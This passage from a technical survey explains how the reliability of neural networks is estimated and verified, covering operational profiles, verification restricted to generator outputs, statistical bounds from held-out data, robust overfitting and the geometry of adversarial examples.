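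One probable reason is that Dong and colleagues' formula counts frequency twice. If the dataset follows the operational profile, common kinds of image already have more balls than rare ones, and the weights then favour them again. In the two-cell example, 1,000 typical inputs would include 900 from the first cell and 100 from the second. A plain average of their error shares gives the right answer, 0.0059. Weighting each input by the frequency of its cell gives

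$$\frac{900\times0.9\times0.001+100\times0.1\times0.05}{900\times0.9+100\times0.1}\approx0.0016.$$

Dong and colleagues attribute the low MNIST estimate to very uneven weights. Such weights also make the estimate less certain than the paper's variance formula indicates, because the formula divides by $k-1$ as if all $k$ balls mattered equally. If one of 1,000 balls has a weight of 1,000 and the rest have a weight of 1, that ball determines about half of the estimate.

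For CIFAR-10, the choice between the two networks depends on the fifth assumption, that inputs are spread evenly within each ball. The adversarially trained network makes nearly twice as many mistakes as the ordinary one on test images, but Dong and colleagues estimate that it makes less than a third as many under this assumption. An even spread means adding random noise of up to 0.1 to every pixel value. In one CIFAR-10 ball, the ordinary network misclassified 42 per cent of inputs with this noise, while the adversarially trained network's estimated chance of error was about $2\times10^{-22}$. A system whose camera produces little noise might still do better with the ordinary network. Dong and colleagues suggest replacing the even spread with natural variations such as changes in lighting, where there is evidence for them.

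### Robots and a hospital tool

Safety engineers need to know the probability that a network makes a mistake so that they can combine it with the probabilities of other failures. They do this with a *fault tree*, a diagram that shows which combinations of component failures lead to an accident. Dong and colleagues built one for a simulated underwater robot that inspects equipment such as pipelines. If the robot's network misclassifies an object, the robot may come too close and hit it. An acceptable accident rate at the top of the tree determines how reliable the network has to be. Dong and colleagues propose using the record of human divers and remote operators as the standard, but they found too little data.

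The robot's network detects six kinds of object, including a pipe, an oil barrel and the robot's docking cage. Adversarial training lowered its estimated error rate, but it also lowered the network's average precision on test images from 0.92 to 0.85. Average precision measures detection accuracy, and 1 is a perfect score. The average precision of a second network, which recognises five traffic signs for a real wheeled robot, fell further, from 0.99 to 0.80 overall and to 0.52 for one-way signs. Dong and colleagues conclude from this case that adversarial training can make a network less reliable if it reduces accuracy too much.

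They also assessed CORONET, a tool that helps hospitals decide whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19. It uses a decision tree with 11 inputs and three possible answers. Their estimate agreed with the result from 100,000 random samples. This supports the calculation, but it can't show that the labels are right, because both sampling methods assume the same labels. The estimated error rate also rose with the radius of the balls, so an error in the separation distance would change the result.

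### Operational profiles for language models

More recent work applies operational profiles to language models and divides their inputs by kind of task instead of by distance. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) discusses an evaluation from *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025). In that evaluation, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9 per cent on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2 per cent on another. Changing only the assumed mix of the two kinds of question substantially changed the model's estimated reliability. By a simple weighted average, the model would answer 84 per cent of questions correctly for a user whose questions were 80 per cent of the first kind, and 62 per cent for a user whose questions were 20 per cent of that kind. The mixes in the evaluation were illustrative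 and not based on measurements of what real users ask.

Measuring the mix is difficult even for a system already in use. According to the 2026 paper, records may contain few examples of important tasks, privacy limits what a developer can learn about each user, and user feedback may be selective.

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) deals with small records by giving each kind of task a range of probabilities. It studies systems in which several language models work together, and groups their inputs by features that predict difficulty, such as the type of task and the available evidence. It uses the *imprecise Dirichlet model*, which in its standard form puts the probability of a task that makes up $m$ of $M$ recorded inputs between

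$$\frac{m}{M+s}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{m+s}{M+s}.$$

The number $s$ determines how cautious the estimate is. With $s=2$, a task that accounts for 2 of 10 inputs has a probability between 17 and 33 per cent. If it accounts for 200 of 1,000, the probability is between 20.0 and 20.2 per cent. Carrying these ranges through the weighted sum gives a best and a worst case for the whole system.

A long record helps only if the profile stays the same. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) combines earlier evidence about a classifier with the classifier's record in operation, using a statistical model that assumes independent inputs from a stable profile. The profile changes if a company moves its cars from dry cities to snowy ones. An engineer who knows the error rate for each kind of road could recalculate the total with new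 weights, as in the two-cell example, provided those error rates haven't changed. Dong and colleagues suggest updating the profile from incoming data and using a program that detects sudden changes.

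## Limiting the check to inputs a learned generator can produce

Most points in a region of pixel values are images that no camera would record. Even in a small ball around a photograph, almost every point is the photograph with random speckle added. A verifier that searches such a region may return a counterexample that will never occur in use, and the developer then has to work out that it doesn't matter.

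One remedy is to search only the images that a *generator* can produce. A generator is a network $g$ that turns a short list of numbers, its *code*, into an input resembling the training data. The second half of the variational autoencoder that Zhao and colleagues used to compress images is one example. If $Z$ is a set of codes and $l$ is the expected label, the verifier tries to prove

$$\forall z\in Z.\ F(g(z))=l.$$

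A proof covers only the generator's outputs for the codes in $Z$. These outputs usually have no volume in pixel space. With a code of two numbers, they form a curved surface in the 784-dimensional space of MNIST images, and changing a single pixel will nearly always move an image off that surface. The check therefore leaves out most ordinary adversarial examples, which depend on small pixel changes. It suits a developer who worries about unusual scenes in front of the camera, not about an attacker with access to the image file.

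### Placing a generator in front of the network

*Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs* (Toledo, Shriver and colleagues, 2021) trains a generator on unlabelled data of the kind the tested network receives, then feeds the generator's output into that network. A verifier can treat the pair as one network that takes a code as input. It searches a box of codes for one that violates the property. If it finds one, running the generator on that code gives an image to inspect.

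Training makes the codes roughly follow a standard Gaussian distribution, so the box lets each number in the code range from $-c$ to $c$. Toledo and colleagues write that $c=5$ covers 99.99994 per cent of the distribution, but that figure is for a single number, and the share of whole codes inside the box falls as codes get longer. With $c=3$, the box contains 99.5 per cent of codes with two numbers but only 25 per cent of codes with 512, because at least one of the 512 usually falls outside the range.

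Their properties concern the network's scores and don't require a true label. For example, a network that recognises clothes must score "sandal" higher than "shirt" whenever "sneaker" has the highest score. This helps with generators that cover several classes, because no single label can be right for a box that contains the codes for both sneakers and shirts.

### How realistic the counterexamples are

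Toledo and colleagues checked 20 such properties on FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes, using four attack programs and three verifiers. To measure realism, they trained a second, larger autoencoder, passed each counterexample through it 100 times, and averaged the similarity between the image and its reconstructions. They used SSIM, a measure of structural similarity that equals 1 when two images are identical. Counterexamples found without the generator had a median score below 0.1 and look like noise or vague blocks. Those found with it had a median above 0.6, and many are recognisable as boots, trousers or sandals.

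This score is an imperfect measure of realism. Counterexamples from the generator tended to score higher than real test images, though they can't be more realistic. An autoencoder probably reconstructs simple, typical images best, and another autoencoder tends to produce such images. Generators with codes of only one or two numbers scored slightly higher than those with longer codes, which Toledo and colleagues attribute to less diverse images. Asking people to pick out the real images from a mixture would be a more direct test.

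The attack programs found fewer counterexamples when they could search only inputs the generator can produce. For projected gradient descent, the number fell from 85 to 71 in 100 runs. Toledo and colleagues argue that when a property has counterexamples only without the generator, those counterexamples are likely to be invalid. But the generator might also be unable to produce some realistic counterexamples.

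### The cost of a larger network

No verifier proved any of the properties for the clothing network alone. With the generator placed in front of the network, the verifier nnenum completed 25 proofs over five runs of each property. However, this generator took a code of just two numbers as input and had only 24 hidden neurons. Toledo and colleagues kept it that small so that all the verifiers could run, and they replaced its smooth output function with an approximation built from ReLUs. The proofs therefore cover a narrow, two-dimensional selection of clothing pictures.

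At this size, the generator made little difference to the running time. The verifiers couldn't handle larger generators and networks, so Toledo and colleagues used only projected gradient descent for those. One experiment tested DroNet, a network with over 475,000 neurons that predicts a drone's steering angle and its chance of a collision. The ten properties limit how sharply the drone may steer for a given chance of collision.

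Without a generator, the search found violations of all ten properties in each of five runs. With an autoencoder's generator, it found 28 violations of six properties. With a *generative adversarial network* (GAN), which trains its generator against a second network that learns to spot generated images, it found nine violations of two properties. The similarity scores were at most 0.11 without a generator and at least 0.42 with one. But the search found no violations of the other four properties with the autoencoder or the other eight with the GAN, and without a verifier nobody knows whether those properties hold for the generated images.

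### Choosing codes by probability

Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner (2024), in *VeriFlow*, use a *flow*, an invertible generator whose code is as long as the image, so that every image has exactly one code. A typical step in a flow divides the values into two groups, $u$ and $v$, and adds a function of the first to the second:

$$(u,v)\ \mapsto\ (u,\ v+m(u)).$$

Subtracting $m(u)$ reverses the step for any function $m$, and the step preserves volume. If the probability density of a code depends only on its $L_1$ distance from zero and falls as that distance grows, the images with the highest density correspond exactly to an $L_1$ ball of codes. A user can then choose, for instance, the ball containing the most typical 1 per cent of images according to the flow.

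Abu Zaid and colleagues trained a separate flow for each digit on MNIST images reduced to 10 by 10 pixels. A flow's outputs for a ball of codes form a candidate region of images, all presumed to show that flow's digit. They proved that classifiers with up to 15 layers label every image in part of the 1 per cent region for the digit 0 as a 0. The verifiers ERAN and Marabou both finished within seconds. On a larger set of codes, Marabou reached its limit of 200 seconds, while ERAN reached an answer within 20 milliseconds.

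A flow can produce any image, but most real inputs still fall outside the chosen ball. Even a proof for the whole 1 per cent region would give only 1 per cent coverage by frequency for that digit, and that figure relies on the flow's estimate of which images are common.

### Paths between two photographs

Verifiers can handle much larger networks when the codes lie on a single line. *Robustness Certification with Generative Models* (Mirman, Hägele and colleagues, 2021) uses this restriction to check changes such as turning a head or adding a moustache. Its verifier is named GenProve. The details and results here come from the preprint, *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2020), where the verifier is called ApproxLine.

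An encoder turns a photograph of a face and its mirror image into two codes, $e_1$ and $e_2$. The generator turns the codes $e_1+\alpha(e_2-e_1)$, with $\alpha$ from 0 to 1, into pictures of the head at angles in between. The verifier checks whether a detector, such as one for baldness, gives the same answer for all of these pictures.

Verifiers that enclose all the images in one convex region fail on this task because any convex region that contains both ends of the path also contains their pixel-by-pixel average, which shows two overlapping faces. Mirman and colleagues instead follow the path itself. A ReLU network bends a straight segment only where a neuron switches on or off, so the segment becomes a chain of straight pieces whose corners the verifier can calculate exactly. The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of layers, so the verifier replaces runs of short pieces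 with boxes.

In the preprint's worked example, the generator's outputs form a chain of four pieces through (1, 2), (−1, 3), (−1, 3.5), (1, 4.5) and (3.5, 2). The pieces hold 20, 20, 20 and 40 per cent of the codes. A ReLU layer replaces negative values with 0, which splits the first and third pieces in two and makes six in total. The first five fit in a box from (0, 2) to (1, 4.5). The verifier keeps this box, with 60 per cent of the codes, and the last piece, with 40 per cent.

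Suppose the detector's answer is right when the second value exceeds the first by more than 2. Along the last piece, the difference falls from 3.5 to −1.5, so the answer is right for 30 per cent of the piece, or 12 per cent of all codes. The box contains points on both sides of the limit, so the answer could be right for anywhere from none to all of its codes. The answer is therefore guaranteed to be right for between 12 and 72 per cent of all codes. Following all six pieces gives the exact figure, 65 per cent. The bounds are wide, but unlike an estimate from random codes, they are certain to contain the exact figure.

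In practice the bounds can be much tighter. Mirman and colleagues used photographs of celebrities, with a generator and detector that together had nearly 100,000 neurons. Averaged over 100 pairs of photographs, the gap between the bounds was less than 0.002, and the calculation took under 30 seconds. Exact tracking often ran out of memory, and random sampling often timed out.

Mirman and colleagues proved that the detector's answers for 32 of 40 attributes stayed the same along the whole path between one face and its mirror image. They proved the same for 30 of 40 attributes on a path that gradually added a moustache to another face. The answer for "no beard" stayed the same on between 83.522 and 83.528 per cent of that second path. This doesn't establish that the detector was wrong on the rest, because "no beard" ought to change if the generator also drew hair on the chin. Mirman and colleagues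 note that the check can test a detector if we trust the generator, or a generator if we trust the detector. If we trust neither, it measures only whether they agree.

*Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (Yuan, Wang and Su, 2023) treats a wider set of image changes as directions in a generator's code space.

### Replacing a car's camera

Recent work uses generators to verify systems that drive or brake using camera images. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) joins an autoencoder's generator to a controller and checks the combined network over flat-sided regions of codes. The paper treats this as equivalent to checking the corresponding set of images, which is true for the images the generator produces from those codes but not for every real image of the same scenes.

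A box of codes is also hard to interpret if the numbers have no physical meaning. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) therefore builds a generator whose inputs are physical quantities. For an emergency braking system, these are the car's distance from an obstacle, its speed, and conditions such as the lighting. A box of codes then gives a range for each quantity. The verifier allows the conditions to change independently at every step, 20 times a second, so a proof covers faster changes than would really happen.

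Akinwande and colleagues divided the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and checked whether the car always stops in time. They also compared their verifier with an earlier one by Cai, Fan and Bak.

| Emergency braking (results from Akinwande and colleagues) | GPU-hours | Cells proved safe | Cells with an unsafe case | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale GAN, earlier verifier | 374 | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
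| Greyscale GAN, new verifier | 1,043 | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| New colour generator, new verifier | 550 | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

Most of the unsafe cells probably reveal little about the camera or the network. Starting distances go up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second, but the strongest braking in the model is 7.93 metres per second squared, so no controller could stop before reaching the obstacle from about 32 per cent of the starting states. The verifier had not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 unsettled cells.

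The new colour generator has 29,000 parameters, compared with 3.86 million for an earlier colour GAN, but its frames are more similar to held-out frames (SSIM 0.823 against 0.489). A more accurate network for estimating distance was harder to verify. In about ten GPU-hours, the verifier proved 120 cells safe with a network that had an average error of 0.384 metres, but only 10 with a larger, attention-based network that had an average error of 0.166 metres.

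The training and held-out frames both come from a simulator. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees hold for the generator and that no formal guarantee relates the generator to the camera it replaces.

### Missing inputs and wrong labels

A proof about a generator may not hold for real inputs, either because the generator cannot produce some of them or because the presumed label is wrong for some that it does produce.

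Suppose each input is a pair of numbers, the generator turns a code $z$ into $(z,z)$, and a verifier proves that the network answers A for all codes from 0 to 5. The real input (2, 3) has the true label A, but no code produces it, so the proof doesn't cover it and the network could answer B. The code 4.5 produces the real input (4.5, 4.5), whose true label is B, so the proof guarantees that the network wrongly answers A there.

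*Reconstruction error* is the distance between an input and the generator's best copy of it. For (2, 3), the best copy is (2.5, 2.5), which is 0.71 away under $L_2$, so a held-out example there would expose the missing inputs. For (4.5, 4.5), the reconstruction error is 0. The calculation doesn't use labels, so it can't detect a wrong label. Detecting one requires labelled held-out examples or people to label a sample of the outputs, as with the embedding gap in text.

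A low average reconstruction error can hide inputs that the generator cannot produce. If 95 per cent of held-out examples have an error of 0.01 and the rest have an error of 0.71, the average is only 0.045. The share of examples with an error above some limit is more informative.

Even a small reconstruction error leaves a gap, because the proof covers the copy and not the original. A stronger query would include a ball around every output:

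$$\forall z\in Z.\ \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon\ \Rightarrow\ F(g(z)+\delta)=l.$$

A proof would then cover every real input within $\varepsilon$ of a generator output, including inputs with small adversarial changes that stay within this distance. The share of held-out inputs within $\varepsilon$ of a generator output would estimate how often the proof covers a real input.

The necessary $\varepsilon$ may be too large to verify. For the colour generator, the root mean square error on held-out frames is 0.118, so at least one value in some frames must differ from the copy by at least that much. Even if pixel values run from −1 to 1, this is about twice the largest change in Kaulen's benchmark, which is 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1.

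### When the inputs change

A proof remains true when the network's inputs change, but it may no longer cover them. In the example, if new inputs appear at points $(z,z+1)$, their reconstruction error is 0.71, while the error on the old held-out data stays the same. Developers therefore need to keep measuring this error on current inputs, perhaps with a run-time monitor that warns of unfamiliar images.

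Reconstruction error doesn't reveal every change that matters. If the true boundary between A and B moves from 4 to 3, the generator copies the inputs as well as before, but the network now misclassifies every input between 3 and 5. If inputs near (4.5, 4.5) become more common, the network makes more mistakes even though the generator and the labels haven't changed. Detecting these extra mistakes requires newly labelled examples.

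Retraining the generator on recent inputs can add the inputs it was missing, but the old proof doesn't apply to the new generator. Repeating the verification could take another thousand GPU-hours for a system like the greyscale braking one.

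## When results on known examples extend to new inputs

A verifier proves facts about regions around known examples, but a network in use receives new inputs. There are two ways to extend the results to those inputs. If the examples are a random sample of what the network will receive, statistics can bound the difference between the results on the sample and the results on all inputs. If the examples are so dense that every possible input is close to one of them, the proofs cover the new inputs too.

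### A bound from held-out inputs

Suppose a developer runs a verifier on 1,000 held-out inputs. For 950 of them, it proves that the network gives the recorded label to every point within $\varepsilon$ of the input. Let $p$ be the share of all future inputs for which the same check would succeed. The share in the sample, $\hat p$, is 95 per cent, but a lucky sample could give this result even if $p$ is lower.

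Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of such luck. Let $Z_i$ be 1 if the check succeeds for input $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $m$ be the number of inputs. For any $s>0$, $\hat p-p\ge t$ is the same condition as $e^{sm(\hat p-p)}\ge e^{smt}$. The probability that a positive random quantity reaches some level is at most its mean divided by that level. Because the inputs are independent, the mean of the product is the product of the means:

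$$P(\hat p-p\ge t)\ \le\ e^{-smt}\prod_{i=1}^m E\big[e^{s(Z_i-p)}\big]\ \le\ e^{-smt+ms^2/8}.$$

The last step uses a lemma, also due to Hoeffding, that $E[e^{sX}]\le e^{s^2/8}$ for any $X$ with a mean of 0 that stays within an interval of length 1. The right-hand side is smallest at $s=4t$, where it equals $e^{-2mt^2}$. Setting this to 0.05 gives

$$t=\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2m}}=\sqrt{\frac{2.996}{2000}}\approx0.0387,$$

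so with 95 per cent confidence, $p$ is at least $0.95-0.0387$, or 91.1 per cent. The confidence refers to the sampling: if many developers did this with fresh samples, at least 95 per cent of them would get a bound that is true.

*Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) uses the same inequality, Hoeffding's, for random changes to a model's input. Its version uses $\ln(2/0.05)$ in place of $\ln 20$ because it limits errors in both directions, which would lower the bound here to 90.7 per cent. Hoeffding's bound is looser than necessary when nearly all the checks succeed, and an exact binomial calculation for 950 successes in 1,000 gives a lower bound of about 93.7 per cent. Neither calculation depends on the size of the network or the number of input values.

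The bound requires the held-out inputs to be drawn independently from the same distribution as future inputs. A thousand video frames from ten car journeys aren't independent, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) assumes only a weaker condition called *exchangeability*, under which the known inputs and the next one are equally likely to have arrived in any order. Its guarantee is also weaker, because it holds on average over possible samples rather than with 95 per cent confidence for the sample a developer has.

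The developer also has to fix the network and $\varepsilon$ before looking at the held-out results. If the developer tests ten networks on the same inputs and keeps the best, the bound has to hold for all ten at once. Allowing each network's bound a 0.5 per cent chance of failure replaces $\ln20$ with $\ln200$, and the bound falls to 89.9 per cent.

Timeouts count as failures. Some methods can also issue false certificates. The method in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) uses random samples to estimate how a classifier votes on noisy copies of an input, so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong. If that chance is 0.1 per cent, 1,000 inputs could produce one false certificate on average. The final bound has to allow for these errors as well as for the choice of inputs.

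Even a valid bound applies only to the average over all inputs. If one class makes up 5 per cent of inputs, the network could fail the check on every input in that class and still pass 95 per cent of checks overall. A developer who cares about that class needs a separate sample of it.

The same formula uses held-out counts for regions like DeepSafe's to give a lower bound on how often inputs fall inside them and an upper bound on how often their labels are wrong.

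### Why training examples don't count

Training adjusts the network until it does well on the training examples, so its results on them are no longer independent draws with the same chance of success as a new input. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, applied adversarial training to a CIFAR-10 network. Under attack, the network classified almost all the training images correctly but only 47 per cent of the test images. Putting a perfect score on the 50,000 training images into Hoeffding's formula would have given an invalid guarantee of at least 99.4 per cent accuracy on new images under attack.

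A valid bound from training data has to hold at once for every network that training might have produced. Such bounds often use the *VC dimension* of a family of classifiers, which is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible combination. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) measures how loose these bounds are on a classification task where the true error rate is between 22 and 23 per cent. The VC upper bound on the error rate is 100 per cent with 50 training examples and 44 per cent with 5,000. Cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest, gives bounds of 61 per cent with 50 examples and 26 per cent with 5,000, using a method that allows for the overlap between rounds. These figures are for ordinary errors, not adversarial ones. The VC dimension of a large image network is usually far too high for the bound to be informative.

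### Robust overfitting

Ordinary networks often keep improving on test images even after they fit the training set perfectly. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that after a certain point in adversarial training, the network instead gets better at resisting attacks on training images but worse at resisting attacks on test images. They called this effect *robust overfitting*.

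| Test error under attack (results from Rice and colleagues) | Largest change to a value | Lowest during training | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

Stopping training early avoided most of the damage. On CIFAR-10, plain adversarial training with early stopping reached an error of 43.2 per cent, about the same as the 43.4 per cent reported for TRADES, a newer method that had seemed to be a substantial advance.

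The lowest errors are somewhat too low, because Rice and colleagues used the test images to choose the best saved version of each network. This bias is too small to explain the rises in the table. For 200 saved versions and 10,000 test images, Hoeffding's inequality limits it to about 2 percentage points, while the error on CIFAR-10 rose by 8.2 points. The errors were also measured with an attack, which can miss adversarial examples, so the true share of images with an adversarial example nearby is at least as high as measured.

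Schmidt and colleagues had already suggested that robust accuracy might transfer badly to new images because it can require more examples. In their model, the label $y$ is 1 or −1, and an input is $y\theta$ plus random noise. The list $\theta$ has $n$ values of typical size 1, and the noise in each value has a standard deviation of about $n^{1/4}$. The classifier averages $y_ix_i$ over $m$ examples to get weights $w$, and labels a new input $x$ by the sign of $\sum_j w_jx_j$.

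One example is enough for 99 per cent accuracy, because the noise in the many values mostly cancels out and the signal adds up to about $n$. An attacker who can change every value by $\varepsilon$ can make all the changes push the same way, which shifts the sum by $\varepsilon\sum_j|w_j|$. Each weight still contains noise of about $n^{1/4}/\sqrt m$, so this shift is roughly $\varepsilon n(1+n^{1/4}/\sqrt m)$. Keeping it below the signal for a small fixed $\varepsilon$ takes about

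$$m\approx\varepsilon^2\sqrt n$$

examples, up to a constant factor. Schmidt and colleagues prove that no learning method can do much better: with fewer than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt n/\log n$ examples, the expected error under attack is close to one half.

The result depends on how the data are distributed. In a second model, every value is either 1 or −1. A classifier that first rounds each value to 1 or −1 removes small changes, so it needs no extra examples to be robust. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that this is why robustness is easier to achieve on MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or white.

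Recent theory limits how far the sample-size result generalises. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, prove that in the worst case over all data distributions, robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor. This is consistent with Schmidt and colleagues' result. Linear classifiers like those in their model have a VC dimension of $n$, so the worst-case guarantee requires about $n$ examples with or without an attacker, which is more than either the 1 or the $\sqrt n$ examples needed in their model.

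Hanneke and Shaeiri's learner trains a classifier on every subset of the examples and predicts by majority vote. With 1,000 examples, that means about $10^{301}$ classifiers, which is far too many to train. The theorem therefore shows what can be learned from the data in principle, not how well a normally trained network will do.

Robust overfitting still occurs in practice. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds it on CIFAR-10, more severely for changes of 8/255 than for 2/255. For simpler models with convex losses, *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training* (Hosseini, Cao and Sayed, 2025) derives a bound on the gap between training and test results that grows with both the size of the changes and the number of training steps. Deep networks don't have convex losses, but they show the same pattern. More data helps. *Expanding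 the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports consistent gains on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet from methods that include training on artificial images from a generator.

### Covering every possible input

The geometric argument needs no random sample and can use the training examples themselves. Choose a distance $r$ and suppose that:

- every input in the support is within $r$ of a training example with the same true label;
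- for every training example, a verifier has proved that the network gives the example's label to everything within $r$ of it.

Then the network classifies every input in the support correctly. To see this, take any input $x$ in the support, with true label $l$. By the first condition, some training example $x_i$ with label $l$ satisfies $\|x-x_i\|\le r$. By the second, the network gives label $l$ to every point within $r$ of $x_i$, including $x$, so $F(x)=l$.

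To make the network robust to changes of up to $\varepsilon$ as well, the verifier has to prove the larger radius $r+\varepsilon$. If $z$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, then

$$\|z-x_i\|\le\|z-x\|+\|x-x_i\|\le\varepsilon+r,$$

so the proof around $x_i$ also covers $z$.

The verifier can establish the second condition if differently labelled examples are more than $2r$ apart. Otherwise their balls overlap and the two proofs can't both succeed. No finite set of examples can establish the first condition, because an unseen kind of input could always be further away. Establishing it requires knowledge of the system, such as a table that covers every encounter an aircraft can have. Held-out data can provide an estimate of the share of inputs that meet the condition. If 950 of 1,000 held-out inputs are within $r$ of a training example with the same label, Hoeffding's inequality again gives at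 least 91.1 per cent for the population. For MNIST, the estimated share would be low, since Geng and colleagues' verifiable balls contained no test images.

The number of balls needed to cover the input space grows exponentially with its dimension. Under $L_\infty$, a ball of radius 0.1 is a box 0.2 wide. Covering a cube with sides of length 1 takes five boxes along each side, with centres at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, or $5^k$ boxes in $k$ dimensions. No other arrangement needs fewer, because each box has a volume of $0.2^k$. For $k=5$, as in the aircraft networks, that is 3,125 balls. For the 784 pixels of a digit, it is about $10^{548}$. The 60,000 training images in MNIST would be enough centres for six dimensions but not for seven.

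### How many dimensions do images have?

Images of digits don't fill the 784-dimensional cube of possible pixel values. Photographs of one lamp on a turntable have thousands of pixels, but the lamp's angle alone determines every pixel's value. The *intrinsic dimension* of a dataset is the number of variables needed to describe its inputs. The number of balls needed to cover the inputs grows exponentially with the intrinsic dimension rather than the number of pixels.

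Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated it from the distances between images. In $k$ dimensions, doubling the radius around an image multiplies the number of neighbours inside by about $2^k$, so the faster neighbours accumulate, the higher the dimension. If $T_j$ is the distance from an image to its $j$th nearest neighbour, the estimate from $K$ neighbours is

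$$\left[\frac1{K-1}\sum_{j=1}^{K-1}\ln\frac{T_K}{T_j}\right]^{-1}.$$

For three neighbours at distances of 1, 1.5 and 2, the two logarithms are 0.69 and 0.29. Their average is 0.49, which gives a dimension of about 2. Pope and colleagues averaged the quantities in the square brackets across images before inverting. Their results for 3 to 20 neighbours are below. The last column gives $5^k$ for the lowest and highest estimates. It is only an illustration, because a real dataset is not a cube with sides of length 1.

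| Dataset (estimates from Pope and colleagues) | Values per image | Intrinsic dimension | Balls of radius 0.1 for a cube of that dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 7–13 | 78,000 to 1.2 billion |
| SVHN | 3,072 | 9–19 | 2 million to 19 trillion |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 13–26 | $10^9$ to $10^{18}$ |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 26–43 | $10^{18}$ to $10^{30}$ |

A low intrinsic dimension therefore helps enormously, but not enough. Even for MNIST, the lower figure is more than the number of training images.

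The estimates may also be much too low. The method assumes that images are independent and evenly spread within each small neighbourhood, which nobody can check for photographs. Pope and colleagues tested it on images from a generator with only ten free numbers in its code, and the estimates settled around 10. But *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that later work found severe underestimates in earlier results from this type of method. It cites a method based on diffusion models that estimates 66 dimensions for MNIST's digit 1 and 152 for its digit 9. With 66 dimensions, $5^k$ is about $10^{46}$.

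### Data on a thin surface

Pope and colleagues also trained networks on generated pictures of two dog breeds. Raising the intrinsic dimension increased the number of examples needed for a given accuracy, but adding dimensions by enlarging the pictures made little difference. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, argue that such extra dimensions do matter for robustness, because they give an attacker more directions in which to move away from the data.

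Each class can be modeled as a $k$-dimensional surface in an $n$-dimensional space. A network can classify every point on the surface correctly and still misclassify points just off it. To be robust, it has to be correct throughout the *tube* of points within $\varepsilon$ of the surface, and this tube is $n$-dimensional.

In one of their examples, the classes are two flat squares, 20 by 20, that lie 2 apart. A grid of 225 points on each square is enough to put every point of the square within 1 of a grid point, however large $n$ is. Balls of radius 1 around those points therefore cover both squares. Covering the whole tube of radius 1 around one square takes at least

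$$\frac{400\,n}{2\pi}\approx64n$$

such balls, which is 191 for $n=3$ and about 31,800 for $n=500$. In 500 dimensions, the 225 balls fill at most 0.7 per cent of the tube.

This growth with $n$ comes from requiring robustness over the full radius of the balls, and it disappears if we require a little less. Suppose a point is $\varepsilon$ off the square and its nearest grid point is $r$ away along the square. By Pythagoras' theorem, the two points are $\sqrt{r^2+\varepsilon^2}$ apart, whatever $n$ is. A finer grid of 841 points reduces $r$ to 0.5. Proving robustness within radius 1 of each grid point then covers everything within 0.87 of the square, even in 500 dimensions.

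Khoury and Hadfield-Menell tested adversarial training with changes of up to 1 on this data. With the coarse grid (450 points), attacks succeeded with smaller and smaller changes as $n$ grew. Grids of 1,682 and 6,498 points made the networks more robust, but a *nearest-neighbour classifier*, which copies the label of the closest training example, was still more robust with only 450 points. They attribute the networks' errors to the space between the balls, but with 1,682 points the balls leave no gaps within 0.87 of the squares, so any error closer than that must be inside a ball on which the network had trained. Training against an attack doesn't guarantee that the network is right throughout a ball, and a verifier would have found these errors.

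The follow-up paper, *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019), replaces the balls with *Voronoi cells*. The cell of a training example contains every point closer to it than to any other example, so the cells leave no gaps. The paper reports state-of-the-art robustness on MNIST and competitive results on CIFAR-10. The method assumes that the whole cell shares the example's label, which is a stronger assumption than that a small ball does.

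### Errors near every point of a sphere

The squares had training points everywhere, but Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied data that no realistic sample can cover. Their inputs lie on two spheres with the same centre in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the network has to tell which sphere an input is on.

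They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 ReLUs on 50 million random points. It then classified 20 million new points, 10 million from each sphere, without error. An attack that moved inputs only along their own sphere still found errors. From a random point on the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error found was 0.18. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

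Gilmer and colleagues put the error rate at less than 1 in 10 million. But testing 20 million points without finding an error only supports an upper limit of about 1.5 in 10 million, with 95 per cent confidence. At either rate, an ordinary test would almost certainly have missed the problem.

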